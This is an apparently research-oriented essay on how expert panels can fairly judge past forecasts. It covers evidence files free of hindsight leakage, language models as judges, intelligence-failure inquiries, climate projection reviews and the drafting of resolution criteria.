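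Organisers can often hide a benchmark score or a company's chip orders from judges who work outside AI. They should ask the judges afterwards what they think happened, to check whether this information stayed hidden. Hiding the forecaster's name is a separate precaution.

The outcome of a war or a national blackout can't be hidden from panel members who lived through it. Members who have already ruled on whether an event happened also know the outcome, so a panel that judges both the event and its probability needs two groups, or needs to judge the probability first. For famous events, the best substitute for hiding the outcome may be to collect estimates from several independent people on the day of the forecast and seal them, so that the later panel has some judgements that hindsight could not have affected.

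### Building the evidence file

The compiler starts by setting the cutoff date, normally the date the forecaster submitted the probability. If the forecaster later revised it, each revision needs its own cutoff. Using the question's deadline instead would penalise the forecaster for not knowing things nobody had yet discovered.

The next step is to collect documents from before the cutoff date, and an ordinary web search does this poorly. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) took 393 Metaculus questions and searched for pages dated before each question opened. Google returned at least one page containing later information that strongly pointed to the answer for 71% of the questions, and DuckDuckGo did so for 81%. At least one page gave the answer directly for 41% of the questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo.

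Later information got in by several routes. A database of missile launches, first published in 2017, included launches up to 2023. An article from 2016 contained no later information itself, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a missile launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but reported that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. A timeline of US–Iran conflict that ran to 2025 revealed an answer by not mentioning a war.

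A language model graded these pages. It agreed exactly with human graders on 76% of a sample of 134, so the percentages are approximate. To measure how leaks affect forecasts, El Lahib and colleagues had a model use retrieved pages to forecast 93 questions, each with at least one page that revealed the answer. The forecasting model's average Brier score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with pages that leaked strongly.

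El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen, time-stamped copies of web pages, though they did not test them. The best time to make the copies is when the forecaster submits the forecast. On Google, 46% of the pages retrieved for questions from 2021 contained later information, compared with 27% for questions from 2025, probably because older pages had more time to change.

Even frozen copies can give a biased picture if they are selected with hindsight. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. The pages may have been genuine, but the search engine had probably ranked them by what interested people later. A compiler can avoid this by choosing sources according to a rule written in advance, such as including every report that a named list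 of organisations published in the two years before the cutoff date.

The compiler must also use figures as they were first published. Economists call each dated version of a data series a vintage. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia keeps every vintage of many US series, so a researcher can see what the figures were on a given day (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, *Reading or Remembering?*, 2026). Few other fields have such an archive. Paleka and colleagues mention that the energy company Enron drastically restated its 1998 to 2001 earnings in 2002, and that many databases no longer hold the original figures. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) also calls for strict reconstruction of data as it stood at the time. If people doubted a figure before the cutoff date, the compiler should record their doubts next to it in the file.

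The file should include forecasts from all sides, especially those that turned out badly, because later writers tend to quote the successful ones. Prediction-market prices, expert surveys and simple extrapolations help show what informed people thought. But members might copy these numbers, so the organisers should hold them back until each member has written a first estimate.

The compiler should also log what is missing, including deleted posts, dead links and reports behind paywalls. Otherwise, members may mistake a gap in the archive for a lack of warnings. A second person should check the file for leaks and, where possible, replace a leaking page with its earlier version. Paleka and colleagues warn against simply deleting such pages, because the original version may have contained evidence that pointed the wrong way, and removing that evidence would make the outcome look easier to foresee.

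### Secret evidence and the skilled person

A panel would be unfair to mark down an outsider for not knowing about an AI company's unpublished test result. But if an engineer used that result to forecast well, the panel should not credit the engineer with unusual insight into public evidence.

A panel can account for inside information by keeping a public file for everybody and a sealed supplement for forecasters who declare, when they forecast, that they have such information. Members would then give separate probabilities for outsiders and insiders. The company would have to deposit the supplement when the forecast is made, because if it waited, it could choose which results to disclose.

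Outsiders should still have allowed for evidence they couldn't see. Anyone following AI knows that companies test models before releasing them, so a careful forecaster would expect the best private system to be somewhat ahead of the best public one. The panel can reasonably ask whether the forecaster considered this, even if nobody outside the company could have known how far ahead it was.

Patent law has long required a similar reconstruction. An invention does not qualify for a patent if it would have been obvious, before the application, to a person with ordinary skill in the field. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the US Supreme Court told judges to establish what earlier work existed, how the invention differed from it and what level of skill was ordinary in the field. Judges may also consider whether others had tried and failed to solve the problem. A panel could similarly define a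 skilled forecaster, for example as someone who follows published AI research and knows basic statistics. Forecasts that such people made at the time would then be good evidence of what was reasonable.

The patent test is weak because judges see the finished invention first, and can then search old documents for its parts and conclude that anybody would have put them together. American courts tried to prevent this by looking for some earlier teaching, suggestion or motivation to combine the parts. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the Supreme Court acknowledged the danger of hindsight but ruled that the lower court had applied this check too rigidly, since skilled people also use common sense. A forecasting panel faces the same difficulty. Limiting members to inferences that somebody wrote down at the time will exclude some that any competent forecaster would have drawn, but allowing any inference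 that now seems natural will let hindsight influence the verdict.

Patent laws also differ on how to treat applications that were confidential at the relevant date. US law can count somebody else's earlier application against an inventor even if it was still confidential then, provided it later became public. European law counts such an application when deciding whether an invention is new, but not when deciding whether it was obvious. The European approach to obviousness suits a probability verdict better, because forecasters could not have reasoned from a document they could not read.

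### Language models as judges

A language model learns from text gathered up to a date called its training cutoff. A model with a cutoff before the forecast could read the evidence file without information about the outcome, which is hard to arrange with human experts. A model trained later can be biased by the outcome, like a juror who knows about the flood.

Telling a recent model to ignore later events does not reliably work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. Some had resolved before every model's training cutoff and the rest after. Instructing the models to use only information from before 2023 closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between the two sets of questions, and only 33% on politics.

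The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from late 2024. The model whose training covered that period scored 0.136, and the one whose training had ended earlier scored 0.204, though they scored similarly on questions about events that neither model's training covered. Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others, even though 98.8% of their written explanations didn't refer to later events. A panel therefore can't use a model's explanation to confirm that its training didn't cover the outcome.

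A little leaked knowledge can greatly improve a forecast's score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a contaminated forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast h and the outcome y, with weight w on the outcome. The forecast becomes (1 − w)h + wy, which multiplies its error by 1 − w and its Brier score by (1 − w)². If the honest forecast was 10% and the event happened, leakage with w = 0.5 raises the forecast to 55%. Its Brier score then falls by three quarters, from 0.81 to about 0.20.

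Detecting the leak is also difficult. Researchers often check whether a model does better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. When Zhang and Stadie applied this kind of check to five leading models, four failed, even though all the questions had resolved after the models' cutoffs. Models legitimately know more about the months close to their cutoff, which can look like leakage. Zhang and Stadie conclude that measuring leakage requires an outside reference, such as a comparable model that could not have seen the answers.

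Arunkumar and colleagues used a memory-free model as a reference when testing what other models remembered about US economic growth. They gave models a date and asked whether growth in that quarter had been above 2%. Guessing normally scores 0.5 on their scale and perfect knowledge scores 1, but some models that could not have known most of the answers scored up to 0.64 because they associated certain periods with strong growth. Six of seven modern models did better than the memory-free model. When the researchers used models' readings of central-bank documents to estimate growth, they could not detect any benefit from this memory, but their test would have missed an improvement of a few per cent.

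Training on later data does not always improve forecasts in finance either. *Does Training on Future Data Pay?* (2026) reports that forecasts from models trained on later data did worse on one measure of investment return, by a median of 1.77 percentage points a year. Zhang and Stadie's analysis may explain part of the difference between studies. It implies that leakage helps most when an outcome surprised people and then received heavy coverage. Many AI milestones fit that description, so a panel on AI should expect leakage to be a serious problem.

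Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on old text. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents chat models of this kind, and *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a separate model for each year from 2013 to 2024. These models are small, and even careful filtering can fail. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on text from before 1931 that can nevertheless give some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Such facts can enter the training data through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books.

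Weak models may also make poor judges. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model answered 43% of a set of school science questions correctly, compared with 77% for a smaller modern model. Such a model would have no information about the outcome of an AI forecast, but it would also be poor at interpreting the evidence.

A more practical choice is a strong model released before the forecast, because a model that nobody has changed since its release cannot contain later facts. Paleka and colleagues therefore treat the release date as a firm limit, apart from later changes to the instructions that the developer adds. Developers' stated training cutoffs are only approximate, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) warns that choosing a model by its cutoff does not prove that it learned nothing after that date. Organisers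 could store a copy of a downloadable model with each evidence file, so that a panel in 2045 could use a 2026 model as a judge.

### A file for a forecast about FrontierMath

Suppose a forecaster said on 18 July 2025 that there was a 10% chance an AI system would score at least 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 by the end of September 2026. Tier 4 is the hardest level of Epoch AI's collection of mathematics problems. When it launched that July with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. If the panel accepts the corrected set as the same test, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.81, but the panel's verdict on whether 10% was a reasonable probability depends on the evidence available when the forecast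 was made.

| Evidence | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Tier 4 launch page and scores as of 18 July 2025 | Include |
| Doubts about faulty problems published by that date | Include |
| Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics, hopeful and sceptical | Include, but show after members' first estimates |
| OpenAI's Mathematical Olympiad result, announced on 19 July | Leave out of the public file; add to the supplement for a forecaster who knew of it |
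| The corrected problem set of June 2026 and all later scores | Leave out |
| Problems that Epoch AI keeps private | Log as missing |

The Olympiad result shows how much one day can matter. Some OpenAI staff presumably knew on 18 July, the day before the announcement, that an unreleased model had performed at gold-medal level. Outsiders could consult a public market on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the Olympiad by the end of 2025. Paleka and colleagues note that people had been betting there and explaining their reasons since May 2023.

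The corrections are harder to treat fairly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A forecaster in 2025 could not have known how many problems were faulty, and the faults could have made a score of 50% harder to reach. Panel members should estimate the chance of success on the test as people understood it then, with some allowance for the possibility that Epoch AI would repair it.

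Most people who follow AI already know the outcome, so the organisers could recruit judges from other fields and give the same file to DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable model released in January 2025, before the outcome was known. If human members who knew the outcome gave a much higher probability than the model, that could reflect hindsight or better judgement. To find out which, the organisers could add other forecasts from July 2025 whose outcomes nobody knows yet, and score everyone's estimates once the outcomes are known. Hindsight would be the more likely explanation if the human members outperformed the model by much more on the forecasts whose outcomes they already knew.

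## How old intelligence estimates and climate projections have been reviewed

Governments have often reviewed intelligence estimates that proved wrong, and climate scientists have compared old projections of global warming with later temperatures. Both had to deal with problems that a panel judging AI forecasts would face, such as vague wording, secret evidence and mistaken assumptions, although neither group was resolving forecasting questions.

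### Inquiries into single failures

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies concluded that Iraq had stockpiles of chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no evidence of a significant programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported on the failure in July 2004. The same month, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, reported on Britain's assessments. A US presidential commission, led by the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb, followed in March 2005.

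Jervis (2006) reviewed all three reports in *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures*. He had earlier written a similar study for the CIA on why its analysts were slow to see that the Shah of Iran might fall.

| Review | Who carried it out | Material | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, 2004 | Serving senators from both parties | The estimate, its public version and the raw reports behind it | Whether the evidence supported the conclusions |
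| Butler committee, 2004 | Privy Counsellors (senior figures in British public life) | British assessments and the government's public dossier | How officials reached and presented their conclusions |
| Silberman–Robb commission, 2005 | Presidential appointees | The agencies' assessments and sources | How the agencies collected, shared and analysed information |
| Study of Iran for the CIA | One political scientist | The CIA's analysis from mid-1977 to November 1978 | Why analysts misread the crisis |

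Everyone knew how events had turned out by the time these reviewers began, so they mostly judged the reasoning. The Japan Times' *Use and abuse of intelligence* (2004) quotes the Senate committee's chairman, who said that most of the estimate's key judgements either overstated the raw intelligence reports or had no support in them. In principle, the senators could have reached this verdict even if soldiers had found the weapons. "Overstated" implies that less confidence would have been justified, but not how much less. A panel giving a probability verdict would need a number or a range.

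Jervis describes a subtler fault in the analysis of Iran. Analysts believed the Shah would crack down if the unrest became serious. When he did not, they took his restraint as a sign that he was still in control, so almost nothing short of his fall could have proved them wrong. A reviewer can look for this fault without knowing how the crisis ended, by asking what evidence would have changed the analysts' minds.

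Reviewers with access to every document also need to know who had seen each one at the time. The Silberman–Robb commission learned that a very well-placed source had sent reports supporting the Iraq estimate while analysts were still writing it. The analysts could not see the reports because they were too secret, but the reports made senior officials more confident. A reviewer who overlooked this might credit the analysts with evidence they had not seen.

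The scope of a review also affects who gets the blame. According to AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers, the White House limited the Silberman–Robb commission to the agencies' failures and excluded policymakers' decisions. Yet Carnegie Endowment (2004) argued that US officials had removed the agencies' caveats from their own public statements. It also quoted Butler's finding that the British dossier may have made the intelligence seem firmer than it was. Similarly, an AI company's forecasters could write a cautious internal estimate and its chief executive could announce a confident one. The panel's charter should specify which forecast the panel is judging.

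The historian Peter Hennessy, writing for the British Academy, compares Butler's review with the inquiry led by the judge Lord Hutton after the suicide of a British weapons expert. Hutton assessed evidence on particular charges and in effect acquitted or convicted people, while Butler's team worked more like historians reconstructing events. The historians' approach suits a probability verdict better, because a panel has to work out how the future looked to a forecaster and usually has no charge to prove.

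Jervis concludes that political bias and excessive hindsight marred the Iraq investigations. Britain's later Chilcot inquiry into the war criticized the government's exaggerated claims. Jervis said this criticism would have looked very different if the war had gone well or the weapons had turned up, according to a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security. Panel members could test their own draft by asking whether they would have written each criticism if the outcome had been the opposite.

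Speed does not guarantee a good review. Four investigations within five years of the attack on Pearl Harbor failed to settle the basic questions, and Jervis thinks the first study to explain the intelligence failure well was Roberta Wohlstetter's, published in 1962.

### Successes that nobody investigates

Governments usually set up inquiries after failures, so sound estimates seldom get as much attention. The agencies that misjudged Iraq's weapons were right about how hard it would be to rebuild the country politically, but Jervis notes that few people looked into this success. A later Senate report did acknowledge it, as The Nation's *Dems Wimp Out on Bush & Prewar Intelligence* describes.

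Poor estimates can also escape scrutiny when events turn out well. In June 1940, Winston Churchill persuaded his colleagues to keep fighting Germany partly by citing estimates of German strength that Jervis considers even more faulty than the ones about Iraq's weapons.

Studying only failures makes it hard to learn what caused them. Suppose analysts ignored contrary evidence in eight of ten failed estimates and in 80 of 100 successful ones. The habit would be equally common in both groups, so finding it in the failures wouldn't show that it caused them. Jervis faults the Iraq investigations for not making such comparisons. A review published by the CIA asked whether the agencies' poor performance on Iraq was a one-time problem or a symptom of deeper ones. Answering that question requires studying other cases too.

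Even an excellent agency that issues 200 estimates a year, each with a justified confidence of 95%, should expect about ten to be wrong. Investigators could probably find something wrong with the drafting of all ten, but they can't tell whether the agency has a problem unless they also read the other 190.

As with the calamity forecasts discussed earlier, the remedy is to choose cases without regard to the outcome, for example by drawing them at random from a complete list of forecasts. The panel also needs a baseline. Jervis suggests comparing intelligence agencies' success rate with that of informed people who lack access to secret information. A panel on AI could compare the success rate of a company's staff with that of outside forecasters.

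### Scoring a whole body of forecasts

A few researchers have scored large sets of intelligence forecasts. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reviewed the reports that a Canadian intelligence unit produced between March 2005 and December 2011. The unit's analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would start a war within six months. Subject experts then determined what had happened, which left 1,514 forecasts to score.

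The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their average Brier score was 0.074. Somebody who always stated the overall frequency of the events would have scored 0.240. Mandel and Barnes divided the score into parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

The 0.182 is the improvement from telling likely events from unlikely ones. The 0.016 is a penalty for poor calibration, meaning that the stated probabilities did not match how often the events happened. Most of this penalty came from underconfidence. When the researchers changed forecasts of 75% to 90% and forecasts of 90% to 100%, with matching changes to the low forecasts, the average mismatch fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. But they chose this correction using the same forecasts they tested it on, and a forecast of 100% allows no chance that the event won't happen.

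About 20% of the numerical forecasts had unclear outcomes, usually because the analyst had not defined the event precisely enough. To check whether leaving these out had made the analysts look better, Mandel and Barnes coded each unclear outcome as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 instead of 0 or 1. The average Brier score rose only to 0.090. This was a fairly weak test, because a forecast's Brier score can be at most 0.25 when the outcome is coded as 0.5. A panel that settled each case as yes or no might find a bigger difference.

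Roughly 16% of the unit's forecasts used words such as "could" or "might" and gave no number. Treating them as forecasts of 50% gave an average score of 0.097. In a follow-up study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, the researchers could translate the wording of only 2,013 of 3,622 forecasts into probabilities. These forecasts were again well calibrated but underconfident.

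These results are encouraging for intelligence analysts, but the 1,514 forecasts covered no more than about a year ahead, so they are little guide to how accurate forecasts for 2045 will be. A panel also can't tell from scores why a particular forecast failed. It could score as many forecasts as possible and then read the reasoning behind a random sample, including some that turned out well.

Intelligence forecasts are rarely scored for accuracy. Mandel and Barnes say that analysts seldom use numbers, agencies do not routinely track outcomes, and some people may fear the results.

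### Turning words into probabilities

Vague words can mislead the people who rely on them. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) recount how the US joint chiefs of staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that the plan to invade Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The chiefs meant about 30%, but Kennedy reportedly thought they meant a higher chance.

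A panel reviewing such a forecast should avoid choosing a convenient meaning after the fact. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, developed a method with four steps:

1. Researchers list every unconditional forecast in a document and keep close to its wording.
2. Several readers separately write down the probability that they think the document conveys, whatever they believe themselves. The researchers average these numbers.
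3. Raters who have seen neither the document nor the readers' numbers investigate whether each event happened. They answer on a five-point scale from true to false, with "I don't know" in the middle.
4. Researchers score the averaged probabilities against the outcomes, as they would score any numerical forecast.

Lehner and colleagues reviewed 14 documents containing 237 forecasts. Twelve came from the private publishers Stratfor and Jane's, and the other two were declassified sections of US National Intelligence Estimates.

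Three people read all 14 documents. The intraclass correlation between their readings was 0.702, so about 70% of the variation in their numbers came from differences between the forecasts, and the rest from differences between readers and random scatter. One reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%, so a panel with a single reader could easily make a forecaster seem bolder or more timid, depending on the reader.

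Averaging scores from several readers makes them more reliable. If the scores of any two readers correlate at r, the average of k readers' scores has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). For three readers with r = 0.702, that is about 0.88.

When two raters both gave a definite answer about whether an event had happened, they agreed 79% of the time. If each rater is right with probability a and their errors are independent, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Setting this equal to 0.79 gives an accuracy of about 88% for each rater. But two raters who trusted the same mistaken news story would agree and both be wrong, so the true accuracy could be lower.

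Some forecasts were too vague for the method. One US estimate described Turkey as determined to eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Three readers put the implied probability that Turkey would succeed in doing this at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two raters disagreed about whether it had happened. In all, 50 of the 237 forecasts never received a usable outcome.

The readers of 11 documents worked years after the events, so hindsight could have influenced the numbers they assigned. Lehner and colleagues compared some of these documents with three that people had read at the start of the forecast period. The forecasts in those three scored at least as well, which suggests that hindsight hadn't greatly improved the other scores. However, the two sets covered different years, and three documents is a small sample.

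The method is also better at checking calibration than at ranking documents. Authors tend to write about likely but uncertain events and leave out obvious ones, so their error scores depend heavily on which events they chose. To compare two AI forecasters fairly, a panel should have its readers infer both forecasters' probabilities for the same list of events.

### Climate models and their inputs

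A climate projection needs a model of how the climate responds to greenhouse gases and an assumption about how much of those gases people will emit. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, even a model with perfect physics would have projected the wrong temperature for 2020 if its makers had assumed too much carbon dioxide in the air, as some modelers did.

Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), tested 17 projections from 1970 onwards. They first compared projected and observed warming from each projection's publication to 2017, or to the projection's final year if that came sooner. A projection passed if uncertainty in the data could explain the difference. Ten passed, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

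The researchers then allowed for mistaken assumptions about emissions and other influences. Climate scientists combine these influences into a quantity called forcing, the change in the planet's energy balance in watts per square metre. Hausfather and colleagues calculated

implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

where 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. For example, a model that warms by 0.6°C while forcing increases by 1.2 has an implied response of 1.85°C. The researchers calculated this number for each model and for the real climate. On this second test, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

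The middle scenario in James Hansen's 1988 projections, which he called perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Much of that error came from the inputs, because the scenario's radiative forcing grew 27% faster than the best estimate of what happened. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model's response to forcing was still about 21% too strong, which was within the margin of uncertainty.

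The number of passes rose from ten to 14 because five projections failed the first test and passed the second, while one did the reverse. The five also had higher skill scores on the second test, so wider margins of error don't fully explain why they passed. But the average skill score for all the projections was 0.69 on both tests. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than predicting no change.

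Some early models had been right partly by luck, which is why the average did not improve. Several from the 1970s left out the time oceans take to absorb heat, so they responded too strongly. They also omitted every influence except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and the two errors roughly cancelled out. These models therefore did well on the first test, but the second revealed their errors.

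The second test has limits. Hansen used the same model for three scenarios, and two passed, but the one in which forcing stopped growing after 2000 failed. The calculation assumes that temperature rises in proportion to forcing, and it becomes unreliable when a scenario's forcing follows a very different path from the real one. The reviewers were themselves climate modellers, and one worked at the NASA institute that had produced Hansen's projections. They published their data and code, so sceptics can check the work.

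Whether to excuse a wrong input depends on what the forecaster claimed. Hausfather and colleagues argue that nobody should expect climate modellers to predict emissions, which depend on politics and economics. Their argument is fair if a modeller claimed only to show what would happen under a given scenario. A policymaker who relied on the scenario being plausible might still want to know that it was wrong.

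### An AI forecast with the wrong investment

A similar calculation could help a panel on AI. Suppose two forecasters in 2026 predict how much the best score on a test will rise by 2032. Both assume that the score rises by a fixed number of points each time developers use ten times as much computation to train a model. Investment is then lower than they expected.

| | Growth in computation | Points per tenfold increase | Total rise |
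|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster C | 1,000-fold | 10 | 30 |
| Forecaster D | 10,000-fold | 5 | 20 |
| What happened | 100-fold | 9.5 | 19 |

C understood the effect of computation almost perfectly but was wrong about investment. D's total was much closer, only one point too high, because two large errors cancelled out. With the actual growth in computation, C's method would have given 20 points and D's only 10. A panel deciding whose method to trust for the next forecast should prefer C's, though D's forecast would have been more useful to an investor who needed to know the score in 2032.

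Forecasters can make this kind of review possible for probabilities too, by giving conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that computation will grow at least 1,000-fold. She gives an event a 60% chance if it does and a 10% chance if it doesn't, so her overall probability is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 45%. If computation grows more slowly and the event does not happen, her overall forecast gets a Brier score of 0.2025. Her 10% forecast scores 0.01 and her computation forecast scores 0.49, so the panel can see that she went wrong on computation growth.

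Correcting for errors in a forecast's inputs can also make the forecast look worse. In the Metaculus tournament that Prieto analysed, forecasters overestimated growth in computing power and underestimated progress on benchmarks. If they based their benchmark forecasts on their expectations about computing power, they underestimated what developers could achieve with a given amount of computing power by more than the raw scores indicate.

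AI differs from the climate in that investors may cut spending because new systems disappoint them, so an error about investment can be partly an error about the technology. A panel should therefore ask why investment fell short before excusing the forecaster. The forecaster would have a better excuse if a war had closed chip factories than if AI systems had performed poorly for several years.

### An expert panel that kept no record

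Hausfather and colleagues could recheck projections from 1970 because the original papers included the assumed carbon dioxide levels as well as the temperatures. A panel of experts from the same decade left reviewers much less information. In 1978 the National Defense University, a US military college, published the panel's estimates of how the climate would change by 2000. Stewart and Glantz criticised the panel's methods in *Expert Judgment and Climate Forecasting* in 1985, fifteen years before anyone could know the outcome.

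The organisers posted a questionnaire to 28 people, and 19 answered the main question by drawing low, middle and high paths for temperature on a graph. The organisers weighted the answers by expertise, averaged them, and concluded that the climate in 2000 would most likely be much like that of the previous thirty years.

Stewart and Glantz found several features that probably made the panel look too certain. The graph covered a range of only 1°C, which may have discouraged extreme answers. Members started drawing from the end of the historical record, so they may have stayed too close to it. They had no training in stating probabilities and no chance to compare answers and revise them.

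The average also hid serious disagreement. One member expected large cooling, three moderate cooling, ten little change, four moderate warming and one large warming. The ranges for large cooling and large warming didn't overlap. The expertise ratings made little difference, so each view counted roughly in proportion to the number of members who held it.

Stewart and Glantz used the published group figures to recalculate the average expected change, counting the members who expected warming four times as much as the others. The average rose from 0.11°C to 0.29°C. They call this a slight shift, but the study's category for little change ended at 0.25°C, so the average would have moved into the category for moderate warming.

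The actual weights could not be tested, because the university had not published individual answers and one of the organisers indicated that the raw data no longer existed. A panel on AI should keep every member's estimate and reasons, even if it withholds their names for some years. Otherwise, someone who later reads a verdict of 10% won't know whether every member said about 10%, or half said 1% and half said 19%.

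## Writing the criteria and the panel's instructions

The criteria define the event being forecast, and the instructions explain how panel members should decide when the criteria leave the answer unclear. Forecasters should see both before they state a probability, because they are partly forecasting how the panel will apply them. A panel that gives its verdict as a probability also needs both, because it has to know which event the probability refers to.

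The main difficulty is choosing how precise to be. *Systematizing Epistemics*, Manheim's post on resolving forecasts, compares two questions about H.R.2280, a gun-control bill in the US Congress. The first is whether Democrats will pass that bill with 51 votes in the Senate. Anyone can check the answer, but it would be No if Congress put the same measures into a different bill. The second is whether Congress will enact a bill like H.R.2280 that restricts straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another. The second question is closer to what most readers want to know, but somebody would have to decide whether a law with half the measures counts.

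### How criteria fail

In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat (meat grown from animal cells) for less than $100. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021) reports that in December 2020 a private members' club in Singapore began selling chicken nuggets that were about 70% cultured meat, for around $17. By October 2021 it had stopped, citing production delays. The paper also reports that the club later claimed to offer ten takeaway portions a week, but that a volunteer who twice tried to order some got none.

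The bet's terms didn't make clear whether a members' club counted as a restaurant, whether ten portions a week counted as regular sales, or whether sales had to continue until the end of 2021. The bettors needed an arbiter, who reportedly remained unsure of the ruling. A similar forecasting question, Metaculus's *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), caused less trouble. It resolved Yes on 19 December 2020, the day of the first sale, so it evidently didn't require regular sales.

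A criterion can also be clear but track the wrong thing. Tradesports, a betting exchange, took bets on whether North Korea would launch a test missile beyond its own airspace. It did, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to comment on an intelligence matter, so the bet resolved No. On Kalshi, a US prediction market, people bet on whether the government would forgive student debt, but the rules counted only forgiveness by law or executive order. When the government announced debt relief by another route, traders who had relied on the headline lost money.

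Other questions fail because the writer assumed something false. Metaculus asked whether Facebook would add a feature before 2026 that explained its news feed recommendations. The feature already existed when the question opened, so administrators resolved the question as Ambiguous. The same could easily happen with an AI milestone that a company had already reached in private.

Some questions can't practically resolve No. For example, a leak could prove that a company had secretly trained a dangerous model, but it is hard to imagine what would prove that no company had. If administrators annul the question whenever there is no leak, they will score forecasts only when the answer is Yes. Forecasters would then get the best score by saying 100%, whatever they believe.

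People can also change the outcome to suit the criterion. Polymarket, another prediction market, once had a bet on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The rules counted the net change in his tweet total, so someone paid him to delete tweets. An AI company could similarly stage a demonstration that narrowly meets a famous criterion. Criterion writers should therefore work out the easiest way to satisfy a criterion before they publish it.

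### Rules or principles

Manheim compares resolving forecasts to accounting. American accounting relies mainly on detailed rules, while international accounting relies more on general principles such as consistency and full disclosure. Rules make results more predictable and are useful when people don't trust the decision-maker. But they need constant revision, because people find loopholes and circumstances change. Principles work better in unexpected cases, provided that people trust whoever applies them. Manheim thinks that forecasters usually prefer rules, while readers of forecasts care more about the intent of the question.

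He proposes principles under four headings:

- Somebody should be able to resolve every forecast, using dates, a method and a final decision-maker chosen beforehand.
- Forecasts should be clear, and should let people express what they actually believe.
- Scoring should be as simple as is practical, known to forecasters and hard to game.
- Questions should be useful, and should share wording with similar questions where possible.

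Manheim would use intent to choose between readings of ambiguous wording, but not to override clear wording. He also recommends assuming that a forecast is about the facts, not a particular source's report of them. A criterion that refers to "the best published estimate" may need an arbiter, but it will still be usable if any one source closes. Manheim thinks some rules meant to close gaps make a question worse, such as using the last published value if a data series ends.

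Metaculus relies more on rules. The resolution criteria bind its administrators, but the background text beside them normally does not. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell writers to leave little room for discretion. As of 2024, the policy was to reject any question that would take administrators more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they thought it important enough. The guidelines suggest replacing a broad question, such as whether the US will decline as a world power, with several narrow ones about its economic ranking, currency and debt.

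This policy makes sense for platforms with thousands of questions, which can't investigate each one at length, and for forecasters, who want to study the world rather than the administrators' opinions. A commenter on Manheim's post added that wording clear to one person is often unclear to another, so principles may not work beyond a small group of like-minded people. Manheim agreed that the harm from uncertainty about how a question will resolve can outweigh the benefit of following its intent.

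The two approaches suit different questions. A writer can foresee most of what might go wrong in three months, but not in twenty years, so even a carefully worded long-range question will need judgement. Metaculus accepts this to some extent, since it replaces defunct sources and assigns Resolution Councils to its most important questions. A panel's organisers can write firm rules for dates, voting and scoring, and state the question's purpose to guide members in cases nobody foresaw.

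### What works for questions due within three months

Bosse and colleagues, at the forecasting company FutureSearch, tested how well precise criteria work without human judges. Their system drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Separate language-model agents rated the drafts, and only questions with top marks for quality, clarity and ease of resolution were kept. After the researchers removed duplicates, 1,499 questions remained, all due between 15 October and 31 December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 settled any disagreements.

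Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Both figures come from one expert forecaster's check of 100 randomly chosen questions. The forecaster thought three should have been annulled, but the system annulled only one of them. The system also gave the wrong answer to two other questions, making four errors in all.

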